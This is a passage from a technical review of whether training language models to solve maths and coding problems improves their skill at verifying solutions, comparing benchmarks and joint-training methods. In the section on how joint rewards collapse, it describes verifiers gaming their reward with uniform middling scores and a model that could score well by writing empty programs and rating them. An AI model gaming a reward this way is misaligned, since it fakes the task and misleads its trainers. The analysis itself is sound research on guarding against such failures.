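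The improvement on other families' solutions is better evidence that post-training helped, although the base and post-trained models judged slightly different sets of solutions. Lu and colleagues count base and post-trained models as separate families, so a post-trained Qwen3 model judged solutions from the weaker Qwen3 base models, while a Qwen3 base model judged solutions from the stronger post-trained ones. The other 26 solvers were the same for both, so this difference probably explains only part of the improvement.

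Format may explain more of it. Base models are less trained to follow instructions, and Lu and colleagues discarded every output without a boxed answer. They also capped outputs at 8,192 tokens, which probably removed some of the hardest problems for models that reason at length.

### Finding the wrong step

A model can judge a whole solution correctly for the wrong reason, because faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the correct answer. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the model must find the earliest wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The benchmark contains 3,400 solutions that Qwen and Llama models wrote for problems ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level. In Omni-MATH, one of the two harder problem sets, 51.8% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained an error.

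Up to five experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics labelled each solution, and Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% on which no three agreed. Even these experts hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions, which the models did not receive.

The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them, so a model that approves everything scores zero.

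| Model | Type | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Mathematics | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Dedicated verifier | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | General | 49.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Long reasoning | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | General | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | Mathematics | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | General | 61.9 |
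| o1-mini | Long reasoning | 87.9 |

QwQ-32B-Preview, an early long-reasoning model, scored 22 points higher than Alibaba's general model of the same size. The dedicated verifiers were six process reward models, which score each step without first writing reasoning. The best one, trained on human labels for individual steps, scored 56.5.

The mathematics models are an exception to the idea that learning to solve problems improves critique. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solves more of MATH than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does, but it scored 12.7 points lower on ProcessBench. The larger mathematics model scored 15.7 points lower than its general counterpart. Specialised training may have made these models worse at following unfamiliar instructions. They also write short solutions with few checks, so training on problem-solving may help critique mainly when it teaches a model to check its work.

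*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested critics on stronger models' work. The benchmark has 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent competition problems, most of which call for open-ended answers such as proofs. Annotators, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, labelled all 1,860 steps and had access to the official solutions. The work took over 500 hours and included three rounds of review. A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake, lacks proper justification or builds on an earlier mistake.

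The score in the next table is again a harmonic mean, this time of accuracy on correct steps and accuracy on wrong steps. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Step score | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Long reasoning* | | | |
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 88% | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 64.0 | 97% | 48% |
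| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.3 | 90% | 48% |
| *Instruction-tuned* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 47.6 | 88% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 26.4 | 97% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 18.4 | 98% | 10% |

The weaker critics fail by approving almost every step. The grading rule makes this look worse than it is, because a critic that misses an early mistake will probably also approve the later steps that depend on it. Still, GPT-4.1 rejected only about one in seven wrong steps, while GPT-5 rejected almost four in five.

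Dedicated verifiers had mixed results. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 at finding the first error in these solutions. UniversalPRM-7B scored 60.3 on individual steps, close to the much larger DeepSeek-R1, but only 26.0 at finding the first error, compared with 45.4 for DeepSeek-R1.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the 2026 survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* reprints the original scores. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, on the same solutions. GPT-5.4 mini rejected about 90% of the wrong steps, compared with about 67% for GPT-5-Mini in the original evaluation. But Barkallah and colleagues combined up to eight runs and counted a step as rejected if any run rejected it. Extra runs can only add rejections, including false ones, so the higher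 figure does not show that the newer model is a better critic.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People cite results like these for three different claims:

- Verification is easier than solving. This compares two tasks for the same model.
- Good solvers tend to be good verifiers. This compares different models.
- Training to solve causes better verification. This compares one model before and after training.

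Each claim can be true without the others. In the invented two-by-two example, the model verified more accurately than it solved, both before and after it was trained to solve problems, but that training raised its verification score by only one point.

Whether verification is easier than solving depends on the task. Filling in a Sudoku grid can take a long search, but checking a completed one only requires looking for repeated digits. Checking the answer to a question about a scientific fact takes about the same knowledge as giving it. Lu and colleagues found larger verifier gains on mathematics and logic than on tasks that depend on knowledge. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at verifying than at solving the same tasks, including multiple-choice questions and programming.

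Pandit and colleagues argue from one of their plots that verifying solutions is easier than producing them. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged their own solutions. For each problem, the plot compares the share of steps the model got right (the solve rate) with the share it then judged accurately (the verification rate). The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems.

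A verification rate above the solve rate is easy to achieve, because a model that approves every step already has a verification rate equal to its solve rate. If six steps out of ten are correct, approving all ten gives the right verdict on six. Rejecting two of the wrong steps and none of the correct ones raises the verification rate to 80%. The plot therefore shows that the models usually rejected more wrong steps than correct ones, but not that judging a proof is easier than writing one.

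The correlation between solving and verifying has stronger support. *CriticBench* (2024) found a linear relationship between models' ability to solve problems, critique solutions and correct them. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, on problems of medium difficulty, verification improved steadily with the verifier's solving ability. The two were barely related on easy problems, and their relationship followed a threshold pattern on hard ones. Models' rankings on Hard2Verify also roughly follow their ability to solve hard mathematics problems.

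There are exceptions besides the Qwen mathematics models. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 21 points higher than the 72B version on Hard2Verify's steps, mainly because it was less lenient. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding by Luong and colleagues that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50% accurate at grading Olympiad proofs. That would still be better than chance if the grading allowed several marks instead of pass or fail.

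### What else differs between released models

Larger models trained on more data tend to be better at both solving and verifying, which can happen without either skill improving the other. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 may differ in size, pretraining data and every later stage of training. A two-by-two experiment avoids these differences by comparing copies of one model.

Developers also rarely publish all their training data. A model marketed as a good solver may have learned from critiques, verdicts or preferences between answers. If so, its skill as a critic would partly reflect direct training, and outsiders could not tell how much. The same problem affects the Qwen comparison by Lu and colleagues, because post-training covers much more than solving.

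A model can also become a better critic without further training, by reasoning longer at test time. Pandit and colleagues ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B at several levels of reasoning effort, and its step score rose from 61.5 at low effort to 74.6 at high effort. Taking the most common verdict from several low-effort runs of the smaller gpt-oss-20B had almost no effect, so longer reasoning seems to help more than repeated short judgments. Some of the lead that long-reasoning models have over instruction-tuned ones therefore comes from how much they write before each verdict. But even at low effort, gpt-oss-120B scored far above Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4.1.

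Training a model to solve problems could still plausibly improve its critique. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for checking its work when the check catches a mistake and leads to the right answer, so the model practises critique even if the reward depends only on its final answers. Chen and colleagues trained three models from 1.5B to 7B parameters to solve problems, but verification improved in only one, possibly because Qwen2.5 models rarely check their work.

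### Judging one's own solutions and other models'

The evidence that long-reasoning training improves critique comes mostly from tests where models judge other models' work, including ProcessBench, most of Hard2Verify, and the improvement Lu and colleagues found when Qwen models judged solutions from other model families. Self-verification seems to improve less, since the gains from verification fell when the same models judged their own solutions. Across the 21 post-trained models in that study, better solvers did not gain more from self-verification, and they accepted a larger share of their own wrong solutions.

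Whether models were judging their own solutions or someone else's therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement in the evidence. It does not explain why the vision-language models trained to solve scored lower, since they were not judging their own answers. Unfamiliar output formats may explain some of that decline.

Models may be weak at verifying their own solutions because they favour reasoning that resembles their own. Lu and colleagues measured the similarity of solutions in 108 pairs of solvers and verifiers from different families. When the two models' solutions were more similar, the verifier accepted more wrong solutions and verification produced smaller gains. However, similarity may partly reflect the models' strength, because two strong models will often write similar correct solutions, and strong solvers' remaining errors are hard to detect.

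*AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests critics on reasoning about audio, also found that most of the stronger reasoning critics judged their own reasoning less accurately than that of other models. Only Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B did better on their own. As in the earlier comparison, the stronger critics may have made subtler errors, which would make their own reasoning harder to judge.

Hard2Verify separates these explanations better because several models judged the same solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. Both Gemini and GPT-5 caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors must have been unusually hard to spot, and Gemini's low rate on its own errors need not reflect a bias towards its own work. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest to catch for all three models, including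 Claude itself. How many errors a model caught seems to have depended more on their difficulty than on whether the model was judging its own work.

A more direct test would have the base and post-trained versions of one model each judge both versions' solutions, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. If the post-trained version caught more mistakes than the base version in both sets, its low gain from self-verification would come from having fewer and harder mistakes to find. If it caught more only in the base version's solutions, post-training would have improved its critique of other work but not of its own. Lu and colleagues tested models that include such pairs, but the paper averages their results with those of many other solvers.

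## Generative verifiers trained on solutions and verdicts together

Some of the earliest evidence on transfer comes from models trained on both solving and verification. Adding correct solutions to a verifier's training made it a better verifier, and adding written critiques to a solver's training let it solve more problems when given several attempts. In both cases the model was also trained directly on the tested task, so the experiments measure how much the second kind of data adds to that training, not what it would do alone.

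### A verifier that kept learning to write solutions

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the GSM8K math word problems and trained verifiers to choose among a model's answers to them. Working at OpenAI with GPT-3 family models, they first fine-tuned a generator model on human-written solutions for two passes through the data. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the verifier learned to predict whether each one reached the right final answer.

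Cobbe and colleagues built the verifier by adding two parameters to an ordinary language model. These turned its output for one reserved token into an estimate of whether the solution was correct. All other tokens kept their normal role, so the network could keep learning to write solutions. Human-written solutions made up half of the training examples, and the losses for writing and judging solutions had equal weight. Since there were 100 generated solutions for every human one, the verifier saw each human solution about 100 times.

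Cobbe and colleagues found that a verifier trained to predict both solutions and correctness labels did better than one trained to predict only the labels. They call the extra objective "a strict improvement" but show the size of the gain only in a chart. They reason that a verifier that better understands the language of solutions should be better at telling good solutions from bad ones.

However, the verifiers in their comparison started from the generator, so even the one trained only on labels had already made two passes through the human solutions. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of continuing to learn solutions while learning to verify, not the benefit of solving training over none. Another comparison comes closer to testing transfer from solving to critique. In it, verifiers that started from the generator did only slightly better than those that started from the original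 pretrained model.

Cobbe and colleagues do not report testing the verifier as a solver. They kept the generator and verifier separate to limit the generator's training. As a 6-billion-parameter model made more passes through the same solutions, its single-attempt accuracy kept rising, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few passes and then fell. They attribute the fall to overconfidence, which made the model's attempts too similar.

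### A verdict as ordinary text

Zhang and colleagues replaced the special score with a word. Their verifier, GenRM, reads a problem $x$, a solution $y$ and the instruction $I$, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". Its score is the probability that it answers "Yes":

$$r(x, y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I).$$

A second version, GenRM-CoT, writes a critique $v$ before it answers, so the score also depends on the critique:

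$$r(x, y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v, I).$$

Two critiques of the same solution can end in different verdicts. GenRM-CoT therefore normally writes 32 critiques and averages the 32 probabilities.

Once the verdict is text, a model can learn verdicts and solutions with the same supervised loss. Zhang and colleagues add the two together:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{verify}}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{correct}}).$$

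In $D_{\text{verify}}$, the input is a problem with a solution, and the target is a verdict, preceded by a critique for GenRM-CoT. In $D_{\text{correct}}$, the input is a problem and the target is a correct solution. Setting $\lambda$ to zero trains the model only on verification. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1/4 for GSM8K and 1/3 for two simpler tasks.

Earlier work tied solving and verifying together more tightly by using direct preference optimization. This method scores a solution by the probability the model assigns to it, so training the model to reject a solution also changes what it writes. According to Zhang and colleagues, Hosseini and colleagues struggled to get such a verifier to produce correct solutions. GenRM avoids this conflict by using a separate prompt for each task.

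### What a written critique catches

The wrong solution to the cable problem does not account for the word "each" in the price of Hulu and Disney Plus. The rest looks right, since 80% of 10 is 8. A conventional verifier has to score the solution without first working through the problem.

GenRM-CoT goes through the solution in five steps. It accepts the first two, the 60-dollar cable bill and the 10 dollars for Netflix. At the third, it calculates the bundle price from the problem and marks the 8 dollars as incorrect. It then redoes the remaining steps with the correct price, so the critique contains a complete correct solution.

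In another example, the critique reaches the right verdict without finding the mistake. The problem is to find Jim's current age, given that John is 28 and was twice as old as Jim 20 years ago. The given solution sets up the wrong equation and concludes that Jim is 44. GenRM-CoT marks the equation correct and rejects only the final line. It then solves the problem itself, finding that John was 8 and Jim was 4, so Jim is now 24. Zhang and colleagues trace this habit to the format of the training critiques, so learning to write such critiques partly involves learning to solve problems.

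Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the GSM8K training critiques with the reference solution in its prompt, labeled "Expected Answer". Verifiers based on Google's open model Gemma-7B scored 91.7% when trained on critiques written with the reference solution and 87.8% when trained on critiques written without it.

### Adding solutions to verification training

Zhang and colleagues tested joint training on three tasks: joining the last letters of a list of words (so "Noah Paul Elisha Rebecca" becomes "hlaa"), sorting words alphabetically, and solving GSM8K problems. For both word tasks, they trained Gemma-2B on lists of two to four words, then tested it on lists of six words for joining letters and five for sorting. For GSM8K, they used Gemma models with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters.

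Adding correct solutions improved verification on all three tasks, for verifiers with and without written critiques. Each was compared with the same kind of verifier trained with $\lambda = 0$. As with Cobbe and colleagues' result, the gains appear only in charts, so relative transfer can't be calculated.

Zhang and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on GSM8K for a Gemma-7B verifier that gives its verdict directly. Adding solution data improved verification at first, but too much made it worse, and $\lambda = 1/4$ worked well.

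Target length may explain part of this. A 100-token solution contributes 100 terms to the supervised loss and a one-word verdict contributes one, so even at $\lambda = 1/4$ the solution terms carry 25 times the weight of the verdict. A larger $\lambda$ could easily make the verdict's contribution negligible. GenRM-CoT trains on critiques, which are much longer than one word, so its best $\lambda$ may differ.

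It is also unclear whether the verifiers improved because they became better solvers. On GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions the verifier learned to imitate and those it judged at test time. On the word tasks, Gemma-2B wrote both. A verifier that has learned how a particular model writes correct solutions may recognize that model's wrong solutions as unusual without being better at working out the answer. Cobbe and colleagues' explanation, which appeals to the language of solutions, is also consistent with this possibility. Testing the same verifiers on solutions by an unrelated model would help separate the two explanations.

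### Adding critiques to solving training

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether critique training improves problem solving. They compared a model trained only on correct solutions with GenRM-CoT, which was trained on solutions and critiques together. $\lambda$ was again 1/3 for the word tasks and 1/4 for GSM8K. GenRM-CoT scored higher on pass@N, the score that a perfect selector would get from N attempts, and the improvement was larger on the word tasks.

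Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because a program wrote the critiques for the word tasks, so those critiques were always right, whereas Gemini's could contain errors. But the tasks also differ in how closely checking resembles solving. A training critique for joining letters checks whether "b" is the last letter of "Jacob" and whether "n" is the last letter of "Vivian". Finding those letters is nearly the whole task. A critique for sorting checks whether each neighbouring pair of words is in the right order, which is most of what sorting requires. On the word tasks, training on these error-free critiques is therefore close to extra practice at solving.

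The GSM8K comparison is more informative because Gemini wrote both the solutions and the critiques. The expected answers Gemini was given were also model-written solutions, so the critiques did not need to contain knowledge beyond what correct solutions already offer. However, the critiques added a lot more text. The training data had at most 16 correct solutions to each problem, while the critiques covered up to 32 solutions, both correct and incorrect, and some experiments used four critiques of each. Many critiques work through the problem again, so the jointly trained model may have improved simply because it was trained on more versions of each solution.

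The gain is harder to interpret because it was measured with pass@N, which more varied attempts alone can raise. Cobbe and colleagues had found that training repeatedly on the same solutions eventually lowers this kind of score, which could have held back the model trained only on solutions. Zhang and colleagues trained their verifiers for 200,000 steps in batches of 128. GSM8K has about 7,200 training problems, so the dataset had at most about 115,000 correct solutions. A solutions-only run of that length would repeat each one more than 200 times. In joint training, verification examples fill most of the batches, so the solutions repeat far less often. The critiques may have helped partly by reducing this repetition. Pass@1 scores for both models would have shown whether single attempts also improved.

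Zhang and colleagues report this gain for written critiques only. Their experiment doesn't establish whether training on "Yes" and "No" targets alone would also have made the model a better solver.

### The combinations that joint training leaves out

The table shows which tests these comparisons include.

| Training data | Tested as a verifier | Tested as a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts or critiques only | Yes | No |
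| Solutions only | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

The two missing tests are the ones that measure transfer as defined here. A verifier trained without solutions might have become a better solver than the untrained model, or it might have lost the ability to write solutions at all, and the results from joint training are compatible with either.

The distinction between joint and separate training matters most for transfer from solving to critique, because training on solving alone improves verification much less. When Chen and colleagues trained separate models with reinforcement learning, training on solving left verification accuracy almost unchanged on average. *Guided Verifier* (2026) reports a similar result for models that reason about images. The experimenters took one model at five points in its reinforcement learning on solving, from the start to step 240, and used each version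 as a verifier to guide a solver. By step 240 the model was better at solving, but not significantly better at verifying than at the start. A verifier with its own supervised training beat all five versions.

Training on solutions may therefore help a model that is also learning to verify, but it may not replace verification training. The training methods also differ, since Zhang and colleagues used supervised learning for both tasks, and this difference could explain the contrast instead.

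### Verdicts alongside reinforcement learning

Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, carried GenRM over to reinforcement learning, with two of GenRM's authors on the team. A model that learns to solve by reinforcement learning already produces a large number of solutions, each with a correctness label. Their method, RL$^V$, uses these as supervised examples for verification while the same model continues to learn solving from rewards. The model maximises

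$$J = J_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, J_{\text{verify}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ weights verification, whereas in GenRM it weights solving. The verification target is a single "Yes" or "No", and each batch has equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

This design avoids two weaknesses of the GenRM experiment, because the one-word targets contain no solution steps and Sareen and colleagues measured solving by pass@1. They found that joint training raised pass@1 over reinforcement learning alone on MATH-500, on a harder set that combines skills from MATH, and on the physics questions in GPQA. The result holds for Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, though again the paper shows the size of the gain only in a chart. Both versions received reinforcement learning on the same problems for the same length of time, so the general benefit of fine-tuning Qwen can't explain the difference.

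The improvement depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Sareen and colleagues observed it with leave-one-out PPO, which compares the reward for each output with the average for the other outputs to the same prompt. Unlike GRPO, it does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows their results as they increased the weight on verification.

| Algorithm | Verification accuracy | Solving accuracy (pass@1) |
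|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Rose from about 50% to 80% | Fell from about 54% to 35% |
| Leave-one-out PPO | Rose from about 50% to 80% | Peaked near $\lambda = 1$, then fell slightly |

Weighting verdicts heavily in GRPO training reduced the model's solving accuracy by about a third. Zhang and colleagues had found that too much solution data harms verification, so mixing the two tasks can hurt whichever one has too little weight.

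Sareen and colleagues also compared the joint verifier with a separate one trained on solutions saved from the same run, and the two were about equally accurate. Sharing a model with the solver therefore neither helped nor harmed verification much in this setting, whereas solution data had improved Zhang and colleagues' verifiers on every task. The test set was balanced, so the lowest verification scores in the table, about 50%, are no better than guessing. Reinforcement learning on solving evidently did not teach these models to give reliable one-word verdicts, although they might have done better if they had reasoned first.

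The evidence is clearer for expressing verdicts as text. Sareen and colleagues added a separate scoring layer to the model and trained it on the same labels, with two different losses. Both versions were worse at verification and at solving than the model that answered "Yes" or "No". Later work has also trained verification by reinforcement learning, and *$V_1$* (2026) reports stronger solvers when the model learns to compare pairs of its own solutions.

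## Solving and verification rewarded together in reinforcement learning

A single reinforcement learning run can reward a model both for solving problems and for judging solutions. Such a run trains solving directly, so it is best compared with the same run rewarded for solving alone. Adding the reward for judging raised single-attempt scores in two sets of experiments on code, but mostly made little difference in mathematics. Reported verification scores rose too, but on some tests a model could have scored as well by giving every solution the same verdict.

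### A fifth of the coding problems become critiques

*Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on about 23,000 programming problems. In four-fifths of the tasks, the model wrote a program, and its reward was the share of test cases the program passed. In the remaining fifth, it received a problem with a finished program and wrote a critique ending in "True" or "False". The reward was 1 if this verdict matched the program's correctness label and 0 otherwise, regardless of the rest of the critique.

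The programs to be judged came from Qwen3-Coder-30B, a larger model that does not reason at length. It solved 32% of the training problems, compared with 44% for Qwen3-4B, so the critique tasks did not pass on a stronger model's solutions. Because correct programs sometimes time out on slow tests, Ruan and colleagues labelled a program correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests. With 24 tests, the average per problem, a program can fail four and still count as correct. The verdict reward therefore trains the model to approve some programs with bugs.

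The five-test average in the table covers EvalPlus, the full and hard versions of BigCodeBench, Aider-Polyglot and LiveCodeBench v5.

| Test and model | Untrained | Solving only | Solving and critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5, Qwen3-4B | 54.2 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5, Qwen3-8B | 57.5 | 59.6 | 60.8 |
| Five-test average, Qwen3-4B | 44.8 | 45.7 | 47.2 |
| Five-test average, Qwen3-8B | 48.0 | 49.8 | 51.5 |

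Training on solving alone raised the smaller model's average by 0.9 points and the larger model's by 1.8, while the mixture raised them by 2.4 and 3.5. The mixture beat solving-only training in nine of the ten individual comparisons and tied in the other.

LiveCodeBench v5 is the weakest part of this evidence, even though it shows the largest gain for the 4B model. Ruan and colleagues used it to choose which checkpoint to report, which inflates the scores. It is also small. A version covering two more months has 279 problems, so the 4B model's 2.4-point lead over solving-only training is at most six or seven problems, and the 8B model's 1.2-point lead is about three. Without LiveCodeBench, the mixture's average lead is 1.2 points for the 4B model and 1.9 for the 8B model.

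The comparison is fair in that both runs produced the same number of outputs. The critique tasks replaced solving tasks instead of adding to them, and the model wrote eight outputs for every task of either kind. Ruan and colleagues do not compare the number of tokens.

They also multiplied the critique rewards by 0.8 in the first phase of training, to keep them from dominating. Under the GRPO formula given earlier, this should make no difference, because multiplying every reward in a group by 0.8 shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor and leaves the advantages unchanged. The balance between the two skills then depends on the share of critique tasks.

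### Too much critique

Ruan and colleagues varied that share for Qwen3-4B while keeping the total amount of data fixed. One run used only critique tasks, so it directly tests transfer from critique to solving.

| Share of critique tasks | LiveCodeBench v5 | BigCodeBench-Hard | Five-test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.2 | 20.9 | 44.8 |
| 0% | 56.6 | 23.0 | 45.7 |
| 20% | 59.0 | 23.0 | 47.2 |
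| 50% | 56.0 | 22.3 | 46.2 |
| 100% | 56.6 | 17.6 | 44.5 |

On LiveCodeBench v5, critique-only training matched solving-only training, a relative transfer of 1. On the five-test average, it left the model 0.3 points below its starting score, a relative transfer of about −0.4. Most of the loss was on BigCodeBench-Hard, where the score fell 3.3 points. The scores on that test are consistent with a set of 148 problems, which would make the drop five problems. The run gives little support for transfer on either measure, since the one clear gain is on the test used to select the checkpoint.

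This result is worse than the one Chen and colleagues obtained in mathematics, where training on verdicts alone matched training on solutions. Ruan and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on critiques drifts towards judging and away from writing complete programs. The subject may also matter, because checking a numerical answer often means solving the problem again, whereas a model can reject a program by finding one input on which it fails, without writing a better one. The starting models also differ in how often they already check their work.

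The 20% setting was chosen by comparing mixtures on the same tests used for the final results, which slightly favours the 4B model's score. The 8B model was not part of that comparison, so its 1.7-point lead over solving-only training is more reliable.

### Better at logic puzzles, no better at choosing programs

The mixture helped more on non-programming tasks than on programming tasks. Ruan and colleagues tested the three versions of Qwen3-4B on four tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the reasoning benchmark also used in the experiments with critiques of a single problem.

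| Task | Untrained | Solving only | Solving and critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time arithmetic | 40.5 | 45.0 | 48.5 |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 43.3 | 43.3 | 47.5 |
| Zebra puzzles | 36.5 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
| Board games | 66.5 | 66.5 | 71.0 |
| Average | 46.7 | 48.8 | 52.8 |

The training data consisted of programming problems, yet the mixture led solving-only training by 3.5 to 4.5 points on every task. Longer reasoning may account for some of this lead. On LiveCodeBench, the model trained on the mixture reasoned for longer than the solving-only model, which Ruan and colleagues take as a sign of deeper reflection. A model that reasons for longer often scores higher regardless of what it has learned about critique, so a comparison at equal length would show how much of the lead remains. The critique-only run also has no logic score.

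Using the same model's critiques to choose among its own programs did not improve its results on LiveCodeBench. For each problem, the model wrote ten programs and 64 critiques of each, and the program with the most "True" verdicts became its answer.

Ruan and colleagues explain that language models cannot reliably judge a finished answer without the reasoning behind it, and that critique training helps by improving the reasoning before the answer. But the critique tasks contained finished programs without their reasoning. A more likely cause is that the model practised on another model's programs, with labels that counted some buggy programs as correct, and then had to judge its own. Ruan and colleagues report no verification accuracy before or after training, so, as with fine-tuning on a teacher's critiques, solving improved without evidence that the model had become a better critic.

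### Comparing two solutions at a time

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models often give most of their own solutions the top mark when they rate each one without comparing it to the others. On one programming problem, 12 of 16 candidates received 10 out of 10, and the one selected was too slow for large inputs. When the model compared the candidates in pairs, it identified the difference in speed and chose a correct program.

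The selection method compares solutions in pairs. The model rates both solutions in a pair from 1 to 10, and a wider gap between the ratings counts for more. The method first compares every solution with at least two others. It then uses the remaining comparisons on solutions that rank close together so far, since comparing a clear leader with a clear loser reveals little.

The next table compares this with rating solutions one at a time, using models that had not yet been jointly trained. Each model chose among 16 of its own solutions, or eight on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues.

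| Model and test | Rated singly | Compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, CodeContests | 66.1 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, CodeContests | 39.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SWE-bench Lite | 28.3 | 33.3 |

Pairwise selection can use up to three comparisons per candidate, so part of its advantage could come from extra compute. Singh and colleagues therefore also compared the two methods using the same total number of model calls. With 64 calls per problem, covering both writing and judging, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 33% on the code benchmarks with single ratings and 45% with pairwise comparisons.

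Pairwise comparison has its own weakness. For one bug in the Django web framework, the model chose a long patch that changed two files and broke something else over a short, correct one, perhaps because the long patch looked more thorough by comparison. When the model rated each patch separately, it scored the correct one higher.

### One set of solutions, two rewards

Singh and colleagues then built pairwise judgment into training. At each step, the model writes four programs for a problem and earns a solving reward based on whether they are correct, as determined by running tests. It earns a second reward for accurately rating the same programs in pairs. Training maximises the sum of the two objectives, weighted equally.

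For the verification reward, each rating becomes a score $v_i$ between 0 and 1. With $y_i = 1$ for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, a pair of programs A and B earns

$$r = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i \in \{A, B\}} \mathbf{1}\big(|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\big)\,\big(1 - |v_i - y_i|\big).$$

The first factor is 1 if the score is within 0.2 of the truth and 0 otherwise. Suppose A is correct and B is wrong. Scoring A at 0.9 and B at 0.1 earns 0.9. Scoring A at 0.9 and B at 0.5 earns only 0.45, because B's score is too far from 0. Scoring both at 0.5 earns nothing.

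### How joint rewards collapse

The 0.2 limit exists because, without it, the verifier learned to give every solution a middling score. A score of 0.5 would then always earn 0.5. If a program has probability $p$ of being correct, a score $v$ earns

$$p\,v + (1-p)(1-v)$$

on average. At $p = 0.5$ this equals 0.5 for every $v$, so a verifier that cannot yet tell good programs from bad ones gains nothing by committing itself. With the limit in place, a middling score earns zero and a confident guess can pay. Singh and colleagues add that, when they trained a version that rated solutions singly, leaving out the limit also made solving collapse.

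Training can also fail because the same model writes both the programs and the ratings. An empty program is very easy to rate, so the model can get almost the full verification reward by producing two empty programs and scoring both near 0. The solving reward may not correct this. When all four attempts at a problem are empty, that problem gives no signal in favour of real programs, but verification training still rewards the model for rating the empty ones accurately.

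The pairing rule removes this benefit. The model judges a pair of programs only if at least one of them is correct, so a problem supplies no pairs if all four attempts fail. The model therefore has to solve a problem before it can be rewarded for judging solutions to it.

Singh and colleagues report no scores from a run without the pairing rule, so the size of the danger is unclear. The verification reward acts directly only on the text of the ratings, so any drift towards empty programs would have to come through the parameters both tasks share, combined with the missing signal from failed problems.

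The rule also leaves the verifier untrained on pairs of wrong programs, although most pairs on a hard problem will be of that kind at test time. A tournament can tolerate this to some extent, because a correct program only has to win its own comparisons.

Joint training can also fail more mildly when one task is weighted too heavily, as in the experiments by Sareen and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues.

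### Single attempts and selection

Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 24,000 programming problems for 150 steps. The model wrote eight programs per problem in the solving-only run, and four programs and four pairwise judgments in the joint run, so the number of outputs was equal. The joint run is at a disadvantage on hard problems because the solving reward has nothing to reinforce unless at least one program succeeds. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, eight attempts include a success 57% of the time, compared with 34% for four attempts.

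The joint run still produced the better solver. On single attempts, it led solving-only training by 2.9 points on LiveCodeBench v5, 2.7 on LiveCodeBench v6 and 8.7 on CodeContests. Single attempts involve no selection among candidate solutions, so these leads measure what the verification reward added to solving. CodeContests has 165 problems, so 8.7 points equals about 14 problems.

Reasoning length may explain part of the lead. Singh and colleagues found that training made the models' reasoning longer, and that outputs often hit the length limit, especially those of the solving-only model. When a model ran out of space, they told it to answer at once and gave it another 2,000 tokens, but an answer forced this way is probably worse than one the model reaches by itself. Solving-only training may therefore have lost points by making the reasoning too long for the test, as it probably did in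 the experiments of Chen and colleagues.

After selection from 16 candidates, the model trained on pairs scored 53.9% on LiveCodeBench v5, and a model trained jointly with single ratings scored 47.4%. The model trained on pairs also led by 6.8 points on LiveCodeBench v6 and 7.3 points on CodeContests. These larger figures reflect both better solutions and a better way of choosing among them, and pairs already beat single ratings before any joint training.

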